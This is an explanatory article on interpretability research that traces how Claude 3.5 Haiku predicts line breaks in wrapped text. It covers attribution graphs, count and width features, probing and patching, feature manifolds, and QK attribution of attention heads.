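# How Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks: the explanation before and after manifold analysis

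## The line-breaking task and the parts of the model involved

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024. It continues text one piece at a time. Many kinds of text contain hard line breaks, including source code, chat logs, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings. If the model is given prose wrapped at 50 characters, it continues in lines of about that length without being told the width, starting a new line when the next word would run over. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain such behaviour by describing the algorithms inside neural networks in terms people can follow. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic give a detailed account of line breaking. They traced the behaviour first through a diagram of many separate internal features and then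 through the curves along which those features lie.

Someone writing a postcard sees the edge of the card coming and starts a new line. A language model receives a list of integers, each standing for a token (a word or a fragment of a word), and the list doesn't indicate where the margin is or how long any word is.

### What the model has to work out

The *line character count*, c, is the number of characters since the last newline, up to and including the current token. The *line width*, k, is the length at which the document was wrapped. The *characters remaining* are the difference, k − c. The model has to compare this number with ℓ, the length of the next word including the space before it, and break the line if ℓ > k − c.

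The formula is easy, but the model cannot simply look up what goes into it. Take ℓ. The next word does not exist yet, so the model needs a guess at the word before it can decide whether the word fits. The width k is also implicit, and the model can only infer it from the lines it has already seen. Each newline gives a lower bound, because the line above it did fit, and an upper bound, because the next word did not. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate their data with the opening of the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters, and it is worth doing the arithmetic on it:

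| Line ends with | Length of line | Next word | Length with that word added | Widths still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ago our" | 34 | "fathers" | 42 | 34 to 41 |
| "this continent," | 40 | "a" | 42 | 40 or 41 |
| "Liberty, and" | 39 | "dedicated" | 49 | 40 or 41 |
| "that all" | 37 | "men" | 41 | 40 |

In this example, four lines determine the width exactly, and two already come close. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish whether Haiku infers the width this precisely. They worked from the looser idea that it uses the lengths of earlier lines as an approximate guide, and they left open how it combines several of them. Real documents are more complicated than this example because punctuation takes up room and some words consist of several tokens. If the original page used a proportional font, its line breaks also depended on the width of the letters in pixels, which the number of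 characters only approximates.

### The aluminum prompt

Most of the experiments use the same example. The archival version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) shows it next to a nearly identical prompt. Both prompts have a width of 50 characters, and the first line is 49 characters long. The text stops after the word "called", where the line character count is 42, so 8 characters remain.

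In the twin prompt, the next word is "tin", which takes 4 characters with its space and brings the line to 46, so the model should write it. In the main prompt, the next word is "aluminum", which takes 9 characters with its space and would bring the line to 51, one too many. The full stop after it would bring the line to 52. The correct next token is therefore a newline, to which Haiku gives a probability of 0.79.

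If the model took the count to be 40 instead of 42, ten characters would seem to remain and " aluminum." would seem to fit. Solving this prompt therefore requires more than a rough estimate of the line's length. The model also needs a good guess at the next word, since "tin" would fit at the same position and "aluminum" would not.

### The test set, and how well Haiku does

Gurnee and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to study how the model treats a given character count, such as 42, in general, which a single prompt cannot show. They took a varied collection of prose, removed every newline, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within k characters. They repeated this for 28 widths, from k = 15 to k = 150 in steps of 5. Because they placed the newlines themselves, they knew the correct count, width and characters remaining at every token, and could average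 the model's internal activity over all the tokens that shared a value.

Haiku adapts to all of these widths. By about the third line, it assigns high probability to a newline in the right places. The researchers measured this on 200 prose sequences, at widths from 20 to 140 in steps of 20. They plot the newline's average log-probability and how often it was the model's top prediction against the number of preceding lines, but they don't give an overall accuracy figure. Even with a perfect estimate of the width, a model would make some errors, because it can still predict the wrong next word.

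Another model also does worse at this task when it has seen only a few lines. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, gave the task to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at widths up to 300. Its first newline missed the target by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when it had only one to three earlier lines. The error also grew at larger widths. These results are distances in characters, while Haiku's are probabilities and hit rates, so they cannot be compared directly, but the dependence on earlier lines is what we would expect from the bounds in the table.

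Even very small models can learn to predict line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Eric Michaud and colleagues, who grouped the skills of a model with 70 million parameters and found newline prediction in fixed-width text among the top 400 groups. This is partly why Gurnee and colleagues chose the task. It comes up naturally in training, models do it well, and researchers can generate and check any number of examples. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that they found clean mechanisms partly because of that choice. A task that a model does badly might not have such a tidy explanation, so line breaking is probably a favourable case.

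### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

Tokens average about 4.5 characters, with a median of 4. The model receives each token as an integer ID that doesn't encode its length, so it has to learn the length of each token in its vocabulary separately. Some tokens add no characters to the line, such as the "Caps Lock" token mentioned in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which changes the case of the text that follows. Some vocabularies also have tokens that combine a newline with spaces or other characters, so comparing models requires a common rule for what counts as a newline. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) counts any token whose text contains one.

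The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each token position then has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. A layer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. In the aluminum prompt, the final position is "called", so any information about the line that the prediction uses must be in that position's vector by then.

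Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. This matters for line breaking because the relevant facts lie far apart. The lengths of earlier lines depend on tokens further up the page, while the model has to make its decision at the current token. Write x_i for the residual stream at the current position and x_j for the stream at an earlier position (or the same one). Leaving out a constant scaling factor, a head computes

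score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

where W_Q and W_K are matrices of learned weights and the dot means the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The vector W_Q x_i is the *query* and W_K x_j is the *key*. A function called softmax then turns the scores for all positions j into positive weights a(i, j) that add up to 1, with most of the weight going to the highest scores. The head's output is

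output(i) = Σ_j a(i, j) W_OV x_j

so it is a weighted average of what the head read at each position, after one more matrix has transformed it.

The score is the head's *QK* part, which determines where the head attends, and the matrix W_OV is its *OV* part, which determines what the head copies from there. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as the difference between the information that flows from one position to another and the reason the model moved it. An explanation of line breaking needs both parts, because a head could attend to the right newline but copy nothing useful from it, or be able to copy a line length but never attend to a newline.

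Once softmax has fixed the attention weights, the rest of the head's computation is linear. It can only stretch, rotate and add vectors, so a single head cannot by itself produce a representation that is more curved than its inputs.

### Features, probes and principal components

The numbers in a residual stream are unlabeled, and looking at individual MLP neurons often does not help much either, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is *superposition*, in which the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and the concepts overlap.

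A *sparse dictionary* is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. Given an activation vector x, it produces a long list of feature activities f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and tries to rebuild the vector as a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a fixed direction that belongs to one feature. (Most dictionaries also add a constant vector.) The training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many features active at once. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features, and they report that something like a hundred features are active at a typical token. Many features turn out to respond to something a person can name. Nobody has to tell the dictionary what to look for, which is its great advantage. The published line-break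 features come from a *crosscoder*, a dictionary that covers several layers of the model at once, with 10 million features. Researchers can also link the features active on one prompt into an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which others.

With a *probe*, the researcher instead starts with a known quantity, such as the line character count, and trains a simple function to predict it from the activations. A linear regression probe outputs one number and is usually scored by R², the share of the variation in the true count that the probe accounts for, where 1 is a perfect score. A classification probe outputs a probability for each possible value, and Gurnee and colleagues trained one with 150 outputs for counts from 1 to 150. A good score shows that the count can be extracted from that layer, but not that the model uses it, so T-Tech describes its own probe results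 as correlational.

*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, shows how a set of vectors is laid out. For line breaking, the researchers average the activations of all tokens with a count of 1, then those with a count of 2, and so on up to 150. Averaging removes most of the variation that comes from the text's content. This leaves 150 vectors in a space with too many dimensions to plot. PCA finds the direction along which these vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most after that, and so on. If the first few directions account for nearly all of the variation, the 150 averages lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and the researchers can plot them there three dimensions at a time.

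### Ablation and patching

Features, probes and PCA describe what is in the activations. To find out what depends on it, researchers have to interfere.

*Ablation* means removing part of a model's activations to see what gets worse. Gurnee and colleagues take a subspace found by PCA, set the part of the activation that lies in it to zero, and measure how much worse the model's predictions get, separately for cases where the next token is a newline and cases where it isn't. Removing a subspace that holds the line count should hurt predictions a great deal when the next token is a newline and very little otherwise. Since any interference might do some harm, they also remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions for comparison. Ablation can mislead when several unrelated features share a subspace, because removing it removes all of them.

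*Patching* replaces a value instead of deleting it. Let μ_c be the average activation over all tokens with count c. To change the count the model works with at a token from its original value to c, the researchers compute

a_patched = a_original − μ_original + μ_c

and run the rest of the model from there. In the aluminum prompt the original count is 42. Suppose they swap in the average for a count of 30. If the patched activations really carry the count, the model should now behave as though 20 characters remained, and write "aluminum" instead of a newline, even though nothing in the prompt has changed. This is a sharper test than ablation, because it predicts a particular change of behaviour. It is not foolproof. Todd and colleagues cite studies in which patching produced illusory effects, or pushed activations outside the range in which the model normally operates.

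### A number on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues explain that although a line character count is a single number, storing it along a single direction, with a longer vector for a higher count, works badly. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise, since the difference between 41 and 42 may decide whether a word fits. With 150 equally spaced counts, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first. The model also rescales its vectors between steps, which discards much of the information in their length.

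The other extreme is to give each count its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Neighbouring counts are then easy to tell apart, but a single number takes up 150 dimensions of a stream that also has to hold everything else the model represents about the text. A count of 41 would also be as different from 42 as from 140, so a small counting error would be as bad as a large one.

A curve is a compromise between the two. The tip of a clock hand, for example, moves in two dimensions, but it stays the same distance from the centre and one number gives its position. If 150 counts are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are about 0.042 apart, compared with about 0.0067 on a straight line of length 1. The circle therefore gives roughly six times the resolution without longer vectors, but it puts count 150 right next to count 1. With a few more dimensions, the curve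 can bend away from itself, which keeps distant counts distinct and lets neighbours sit even further apart.

Such a curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number tells you where you are on it. Its extrinsic dimension, that of the space it sits in, is larger. Interpretability researchers call the curve a *feature manifold*. To read a count off it, one projects the activation onto the subspace that contains the curve, then finds the nearest point on the curve. That point gives the model's estimate of the count, and Gurnee and colleagues use the length of the projected vector as a measure of confidence in the estimate.

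## First attempts and the first attribution graph

The curve came late in this research. The first researchers to single out line breaking inside a language model, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), were studying why language models improve so steadily as they grow, not geometry or text layout. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, they proposed that a model learns a long series of separate skills, starting with the ones it uses most often. To check this against a real model, they needed a list of its skills, and they wanted to make it without deciding beforehand what would be on it.

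### One skill among hundreds

Michaud and colleagues used the smallest model in the open Pythia family, which has 70 million parameters, or 19 million without the embeddings. For each token, they computed the gradient of the model's error, meaning how much the error would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. If two predictions rely on the same internal mechanism, their gradients should point in similar directions. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients for 10,000 tokens, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 groups. One of their example groups is the newline group that Gurnee and colleagues later cited.

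The number 400 was a setting of the algorithm, so it doesn't show how line breaking ranks among the model's skills. The choice of tokens is more informative, because they kept only tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the correct token a probability above 90 percent. They also left out tokens the model could have predicted by repeating a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. So even this tiny model sometimes predicted a line break with high confidence, and copying of that kind doesn't explain it.

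How the model did it was still unknown. Michaud and colleagues say that their groups only provide examples of skills for others to study. Their method also treats each token as the product of a single skill, an assumption they call likely unrealistic. The assumption seems especially doubtful for a line break, which depends on both the next word and the length of the line.

A commenter on an online forum then tried to find part of the mechanism in the same small model. Another researcher had described a direction in embedding space that tracks how many characters a token has. A model that counts characters needs token lengths, so removing this direction should disrupt its line breaks. The commenter wrapped some text by hand and saw the probability of a newline rise over the last couple of tokens in most lines. Removing the direction from the embeddings, or adding more of it, had little or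 no effect on this rise. The other researcher replied that in a different model the same kind of intervention had mattered a lot for ending lines after 80 characters. Both wondered whether token length might be represented in several directions. These were quick, informal checks, but Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku does represent token lengths in more than one direction.

### Probing and patching without features

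The Anthropic team began in much the same way, by guessing what the model stores and then testing for it. This was partly deliberate. To test whether features were useful, they wanted to see how much they could learn from probing and patching without an attribution graph. They made little progress, and Gurnee and colleagues describe three things they got wrong.

The researchers didn't know which quantities to look for. They trained probes on mixtures, such as "a fusion of the current token position and the line width", instead of treating the line character count and the line width as two variables. They don't give a formula, but the fraction of the line already used would be one such mixture. A token 40 characters into a 50-character line and a token 80 characters into a 100-character line would then both be labeled 0.8, although the model represents them quite differently. This would also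 ruin a patching experiment, because the average activation for 0.8 would blend many counts and widths, and swapping it in would not set either one to a definite value.

They also looked for the line width in the wrong place. Haiku turned out to represent it only on the newline tokens, though it was natural to expect it at every token, since the model might need it at any of them. In the aluminum prompt, the line width is stored at least a line above the word "called", so a probe at that word would not detect it.

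The last mistake was the type of probe. They started with linear regression, which looks for one direction along which the quantity grows. This kind of probe can fit very well and still miss the shape of the representation. When the team later fitted one to the right variable, the line character count after layer 1, it reached an R² of 0.985, even though the count lies on a curve. Similarly, you can roughly estimate how far along a coil spring's wire a point is from its position along the spring's axis, without learning that the wire is coiled.

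This account is one team's recollection, and nobody ran a controlled comparison between two groups of researchers. The people who later read the graph had also already learned from the earlier failures. Still, the details show that features helped by giving the team the list of variables it lacked. The features came from a sparse dictionary, which doesn't require anyone to name the variables in advance. Probes worked well once the team knew what to probe for and at which tokens, so probing itself wasn't the main problem.

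### How to build an attribution graph

The basic recipe for an attribution graph comes from Ameisen and colleagues. To get around the MLPs and their hard-to-read neurons, they train a *cross-layer transcoder*. This is a sparse dictionary with a different job from the one that rebuilds an activation vector from itself: it takes the vector going into an MLP and predicts what comes out. Each feature reads the residual stream x at one layer, and its activity is

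a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

where W_enc is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The feature can then add to the predicted MLP output at its own layer and at all later layers.

Replacing the MLPs with these features produces a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on a test that left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict. To correct for this on a given prompt, the researchers add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. The outputs then match exactly, although the replacement may still compute them differently.

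The next step is to freeze the attention patterns. The researchers run the original model on the prompt, record how much each head attends to each position, and treat these weights as constants. They do the same with the scaling factors in the model's normalization steps. Everything that happens between one feature and the next is now linear, which gives the edges of the graph a precise meaning. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

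edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activity of the source, and w(s → t) adds up all the routes by which its output can reach the target, whether directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. The input to a feature is simply the sum of the edges that lead into it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a target feature needs an input of at least 3 to become active. A feature for the expected next word contributes 1.5, and a feature for the approaching end of the line contributes 2. Neither is enough alone, but together they contribute 3.5, so the target feature is active only when a particular word is expected and the line is nearly full.

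Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt tokens, error terms and possible outputs. Error nodes have no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there without an explanation.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers need a way to decide which nodes matter. They make all edge values positive and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting table of numbers M. An entry of M gives the share of a node's input that comes directly from another node, an entry of M × M gives the share that arrives in two steps, and so on. Adding up the paths of every length gives

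B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of B that lead to the output tokens give each node's *influence*, weighted by the probability of each output. If a feature supplies 40 percent of the input to the newline output, for example, and a second feature supplies 30 percent of the first one's input, that path adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the second feature's influence. Because the signs have been dropped, a feature that strongly suppresses the output can rank as high as one that promotes it.

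With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80 percent of the total influence. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

What remains is often still too much to read, so the researchers merge features that do the same job on the prompt. In one example, the model has to form an acronym, and three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so they draw the three as one box in the diagram. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so a published graph depends partly on human judgment about which differences matter. Gurnee and colleagues likewise show the line-break graph in a simplified form.

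### A different dictionary for the line-break graph

The line-break graph departs from this recipe in one way, by taking its features from a crosscoder instead of a transcoder. The change goes back to *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, in which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) sought to identify the attention heads that carry each edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They avoided this by training a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer and computing edges only between neighbouring layers. Several heads can still contribute to an edge, but the edge can no longer run through a chain of them. They describe extending the method to crosscoders as straightforward.

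Using residual-stream features makes attention easier to study and MLPs harder. An edge between two of these features has to pass through the MLP's nonlinear step, which transcoder features bypass. The MLP's share of the edge is therefore estimated with a gradient, which holds for small changes around this particular prompt. Kamath and colleagues warn that such edges may be uninterpretable, or valid only for the one prompt. In the line-break graph, then, a feature's input is only approximately the sum of its edges.

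Even with transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses. They compared the influence their graphs assign to one feature over another with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. That is high enough to suggest where to look, but a single edge can easily be wrong. They also found that the replacement model's errors add up over many layers.

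### The graph for the aluminum prompt

The graph traces Haiku's prediction of a newline back from "called", the last word of the aluminum prompt.

In layers 1 and 2, two features on "called" respond to the position in the line. One seemed to be active when the line character count was between about 35 and 55, and the other when it was between about 45 and 65. Taken literally, these labels put the count between 45 and 55, but the real count is 42, so the second feature is active slightly outside its labeled range. The labels are evidently rough, and the model's own estimate is also a bit noisy, since classification probes trained after layer 1 are typically off by about 5 characters. How active each feature is also carries information, which the graph's labels leave out.

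These two belong to a larger family of count features. The graph also contains position features on "also", the token just before "called".

Other features, active on the newline tokens, respond to the width of the previous line. The archival version prints the full prompt, so we can check how closely its line breaks determine the width. Its two complete lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the words that didn't fit on them are "the" and "element", so the width could be anything from 49 to 52. At 49 or 50, "aluminum" doesn't fit. At 51 the word fits but the full stop after it doesn't, and at 52 both fit. The newline is therefore a sensible prediction but not a certain one, which may be one reason Haiku doesn't give it a probability closer to 1.

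The count and width features together activate *boundary-detecting* features about a third of the way through the model. These respond to how close the line is to its limit, regardless of the next word.

Another path through the graph leads to a "say aluminum" feature, which promotes "aluminum" as the next word. For this, the model must connect the atomic number 13 with the name of an element, which is unrelated to the layout of the text. Gurnee and colleagues explain this part entirely with features and offer no geometric account of it. In the twin prompt about tin, the atomic number 50 is as long as 13, so the line length stays the same and only this path needs to change.

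The two paths meet at a late feature that is active when the next word would run past the line width. This *break-predictor* feature has the greatest influence of any feature in the graph. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two largest inputs are the "say aluminum" feature and a boundary-detecting feature. The "say aluminum" feature promotes "aluminum" but also helps prevent it, because the model needs some indication of which word is coming to determine that it won't fit.

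### Break predictors and break suppressors

Gurnee and colleagues also found features with the opposite effect, which they call *break suppressors*. To compare the types, they averaged each feature's activity over many tokens for each combination of characters remaining and length of the next token.

| Type of feature | When it is active | Depends on the next token's length | Effect on the newline |
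|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-detecting | The line is close to its limit | No | Raises it through the break predictor |
| Break-predictor | The next token would overrun the line | Yes | Raises it directly |
| Break-suppressor | The next token would just fit | Yes | Lowers it directly |

They used the token that actually came next in the text, which isn't always the one Haiku expected, so the averages slightly blur the boundary between the types.

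The predictors and suppressors each belong to a larger family of features. One feature of each kind also lowers the probability of long tokens in general. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a hedge, because the model may be wrong about both the next word and whether a newline comes next, but if the line continues, the next token has to be short enough to fit.

One of Haiku's zero-width marker tokens indicates that the token after it starts with a capital letter. Before "Aluminum", the next token would be this marker, which always fits on the line. Break predictors are sometimes active in such cases anyway, because the marker has to stay next to its word and the word is too long to fit. At least some break predictors therefore depend on more than the length of the next token.

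### The three-step account

From this graph, Gurnee and colleagues drew an account of the whole computation:

1. The model adds up token lengths to get the line character count c and the line width k.
2. It combines them into an estimate of the characters remaining, k − c.
3. It compares this estimate with the length ℓ of the expected next word and breaks the line if the word doesn't fit.

The graph showed that the intermediate quantities have their own features, and it showed at which tokens and roughly at what depth they appear. The earlier probing had not provided this information, and we could not have derived it from the definition of the task. We could have written down the steps themselves before looking inside the model, because any method that works has to do something equivalent. But a network could get the right answer without representing k − c as a separate quantity, and it could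 keep the width at every token instead of on the newlines.

The account explains step two least well. The graph shows count and width features feeding into boundary-detecting features, but a graph with frozen attention can only show additive contributions, and adding these contributions cannot perform the subtraction that step two requires. Ameisen and colleagues make this argument for a model that adds two numbers, and it also applies to subtraction.

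Suppose a feature should be active whenever 5 characters remain. It then has to be active at a count of 45 in a 50-character line and at a count of 95 in a 100-character line. Let f(c) be the input it receives from the count and g(k) the input from the width, and let T be its threshold. We need

f(45) + g(50) > T and f(95) + g(100) > T.

Adding the two and regrouping gives

[f(45) + g(100)] + [f(95) + g(50)] > 2T

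so at least one of the brackets must also exceed T. The feature would then be active with 55 characters remaining, or on a line that had run 45 characters over its limit. No choice of f and g avoids this.

So a general detector for the end of the line needs an intermediate step that does more than add the counts. That step could be a layer of features for particular combinations, similar to how Haiku adds two-digit numbers. It could also be attention, since an attention score multiplies information from two positions. The attribution graph holds attention scores fixed, so it cannot show whether attention combines the counts in this way. Kamath and colleagues developed QK attributions to examine this part of the computation.

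### Dozens of features that looked alike

The published graph's neat labels also make the early work look easier than it was. After finding some relevant features, the team was still confused about what they represented. Gurnee and colleagues write that they saw dozens of features that were "vaguely about newlines and linebroken text" and couldn't tell them apart by looking through examples.

Researchers usually label a feature by reading passages in which it is strongly active, with the relevant tokens highlighted. This works well for a feature that responds to the word "digital". For a count feature, the highlighted tokens are ordinary words in wrapped prose, and they differ from one passage to the next. They all stand, say, 35 to 55 characters into their lines, but hardly anyone would notice this without counting. About the best label a reader could give is "something to do with line breaks".

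The synthetic dataset solved the problem by letting the researchers plot a feature's average activity against the known count and width. In these plots, a feature that had seemed to be about newlines in general peaked at a certain count or distance from the limit.

One family of features is active after a line break and responds to how much space was left on the line that just ended. These features help the model predict what comes after the break, rather than decide where to break. If a line stopped 9 characters short of the limit, the first word of the next line must be fairly long, or it would have fitted on the line above. This family would have been particularly easy to overlook, and Gurnee and colleagues remark that it would be tempting to dismiss its members as mere "newline" features.

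Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty with arithmetic. They misread several of Haiku's addition features when they relied on text examples alone. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9. They first thought it represented any sum ending in 5, because of what came after it in the examples. They corrected such mistakes by plotting the features over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

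The dictionary provided candidate features, the graph identified those that mattered for a prediction, and data with known counts showed what they measured. None of these steps involved curves. The last step was possible because, for this task, a program can label every token with its line character count. No such program exists for a feature that responds to, say, a particular kind of harmful request. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that better automatic labels, produced with the help of AI agents, would speed up this kind of work, especially where answers are harder to check.

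### Graphs for two open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot rebuild the aluminum graph. To give others a starting point, Gurnee and colleagues shared graphs of a fixed-width line-break prompt for two open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B.

The tools for making such graphs were already available. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library for popular open models, with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models. The site soon added Qwen 3 4B. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) described how users could test a graph by strengthening or suppressing groups of features to see how the output changed. In Lin's example, the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas,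 and suppressing the "Texas" step changed its answer from Austin to Albany. Users could run these tests on Gemma but not yet on Qwen.

Prompts for Qwen could have at most 64 tokens, which is five or six lines of 50 characters at about four and a half characters per token, so a prompt like the aluminum one fits. But the shared graphs use transcoders, so their attention patterns are frozen too. They can show that information from an earlier newline reached the end of the current line, but not why an attention head attended to that newline.

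## What the graph did not explain about attention

In the line-break graph, features on an earlier newline lead to features on "called", the last word of the aluminum prompt. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so some head must have moved information from the newline into the residual stream at "called". How much it added depends on how strongly it attended to the newline. The graph copies that strength from the original model and treats it as a constant.

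Treating the attention weight as a constant hides the comparison of lengths in line breaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head would add 10 to the input of a boundary-detecting feature if it gave the newline all of its attention. With 8 characters remaining, it gives the newline 60 percent of its attention and adds 6. With 30 characters remaining, it gives the newline 2 percent and adds 0.2. The newline holds the same line width in both cases, and the head copies the same information from it. Only the attention weight differs, so the model must have compared the character count with the line width before the head copied anything. A graph of the first case would show an edge of 6 but not the comparison.

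The graph also understates the influence of the count features on "called". These features can make a head attend to the newline, but a graph with frozen attention leaves out this influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspected the same problem in their acronym example, where the model has to abbreviate "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had very little influence in the graph, and they think it mainly affected the attention patterns.

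For some prompts, the graph leaves out nearly everything of interest. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but not to the fact that it came right after "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases. The line-break graph is more useful because it identifies the quantities the model uses.

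Anthropic researchers had already tried other ways to study attention. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe dictionaries trained on the output of attention layers, and *multi-token transcoders*, whose features carry information from one token to another. Both methods show what information the attention heads move, but they rely on the original model's attention patterns, so they cannot explain how those patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues considered explaining the patterns the core remaining problem.

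### Writing the attention score as pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues' method, published in July 2025, starts from the attention score, which softmax later turns into a weight. The score is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in each of the two residual streams when the other is fixed, so we can write both streams as sums of features and multiply out the brackets.

Let i be the attending token and j the token it may attend to. Call the feature activities f at token i and g at token j. Then

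x_i = Σ_p f_p d_p + b + e_i

x_j = Σ_q g_q d_q + b + e_j

where b is the dictionary's constant vector and e is the error, the part of the stream that the features fail to rebuild. Putting these into the formula for the score gives

score(i, j) = Σ_p Σ_q f_p g_q (W_Q d_p) · (W_K d_q) + terms that contain b or e

Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown *QK attribution*. Each term in the double sum multiplies the activities of one pair of features by a weight, (W_Q d_p) · (W_K d_q), which depends on the head and the two features but not on the prompt.

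*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) had already used the formula on a small model that plays the board game Othello. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to GPT-2. GPT-2 splits "WebM" into "Web" and "M". When "Web" appeared a second time, an attention head attended to the first "M", mainly because a "Web" feature on the second "Web" paired with a "previous token was Web" feature on the "M".

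For line breaking, suppose two count features are active on "called" and two width features are active on the newline. The activities are in brackets, and all the numbers are invented:

| Feature on "called" | Previous line 40–60 (2) | Previous line 55–80 (1) | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count 35–50 (3) | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 3 × 1 × (−0.5) = −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Count 45–65 (1) | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 |
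| Column total | 7 | −0.5 | 6.5 |

The score is 6.5, and most of it comes from one pair. By total, the top query feature is "count 35–50" and the top key feature is "previous line 40–60". Now suppose the count were 8 and the newline stayed the same. Neither count feature would be active, but another one, for counts up to 15, might have an activity of 3 and a weight of −1 with each width feature. The score would then be −6 − 3 = −9.

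Attention can detect the end of a line at any width because it multiplies count features by width features. Adding a count term and a width term cannot do this. The head can give each matching pair of features a weight of +1 and each mismatched pair a weight of −1, so the score is high for a count of 45 in a 50-character line and for 95 in a 100-character line, but low if the widths are swapped.

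The drawback is the number of terms. If each token has a hundred active features, there are 10,000 feature pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens. The researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest ones.

### Which head carried the edge

Explaining a head's attention only helps if we know what the head contributed to the prediction. Kamath and colleagues therefore also split each edge of the graph among the heads. For a source feature s on token j and a target feature t on token i in the next layer, the share of head h is

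loading(h) = f_s f_t × a_h(i, j) × (d_t · W_OV d_s)

where f_s and f_t are the activities of the two features, a_h(i, j) is the head's attention weight, and W_OV is the head's output matrix. The last bracket measures how far the head turns the source feature's direction into the target's. These shares are called *head loadings*. A researcher can start from an edge, find the heads with the highest loadings, and look up the feature pairs behind their attention.

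This only works if there are features at every layer. Suppose a model has 20 heads per layer, and information can also skip the heads in a layer. There are then 21¹⁰ routes between two features ten layers apart, or about 17 trillion, even before counting the tokens they could pass through. Between features in neighbouring layers, there are only 20 heads to check. The scores also need features at every layer, because the method has to describe the residual stream at the layer where each head reads it.

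Kamath and colleagues also tried using multi-token transcoders and dictionaries for attention outputs as intermediate nodes in the graph, but reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated it. Dictionaries trained on the residual stream itself describe the stream separately at each layer.

Freezing attention is still common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, treats the attention patterns as constants and leaves explaining them to future work. But some public tools now include attention nodes in their graphs, such as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)*, which covers the open model Qwen3-1.7B and lists the query and key features behind those nodes.

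### A comparison made by attention

One of Kamath and colleagues' examples resembles line breaking because the model has to judge whether two things fit together. Haiku answered "Yes" when they asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when they changed "yellow" to "red". In both graphs, the path led back to fairly similar features on the word "banana", so the graphs did not explain why the answers differed.

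The head loadings showed what the graph did not, that one set of heads carried the edge in the yellow case and another set carried it in the red case. In the first set, a "yellow" feature on the query side and "banana" features on the key side raised the attention score, while "red" lowered it. In the second set, the reverse was true. When the researchers weakened "yellow" and added "red" on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The heads seem to check directly whether the stated color matches the banana. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out what color a banana is and then compares the two colors.

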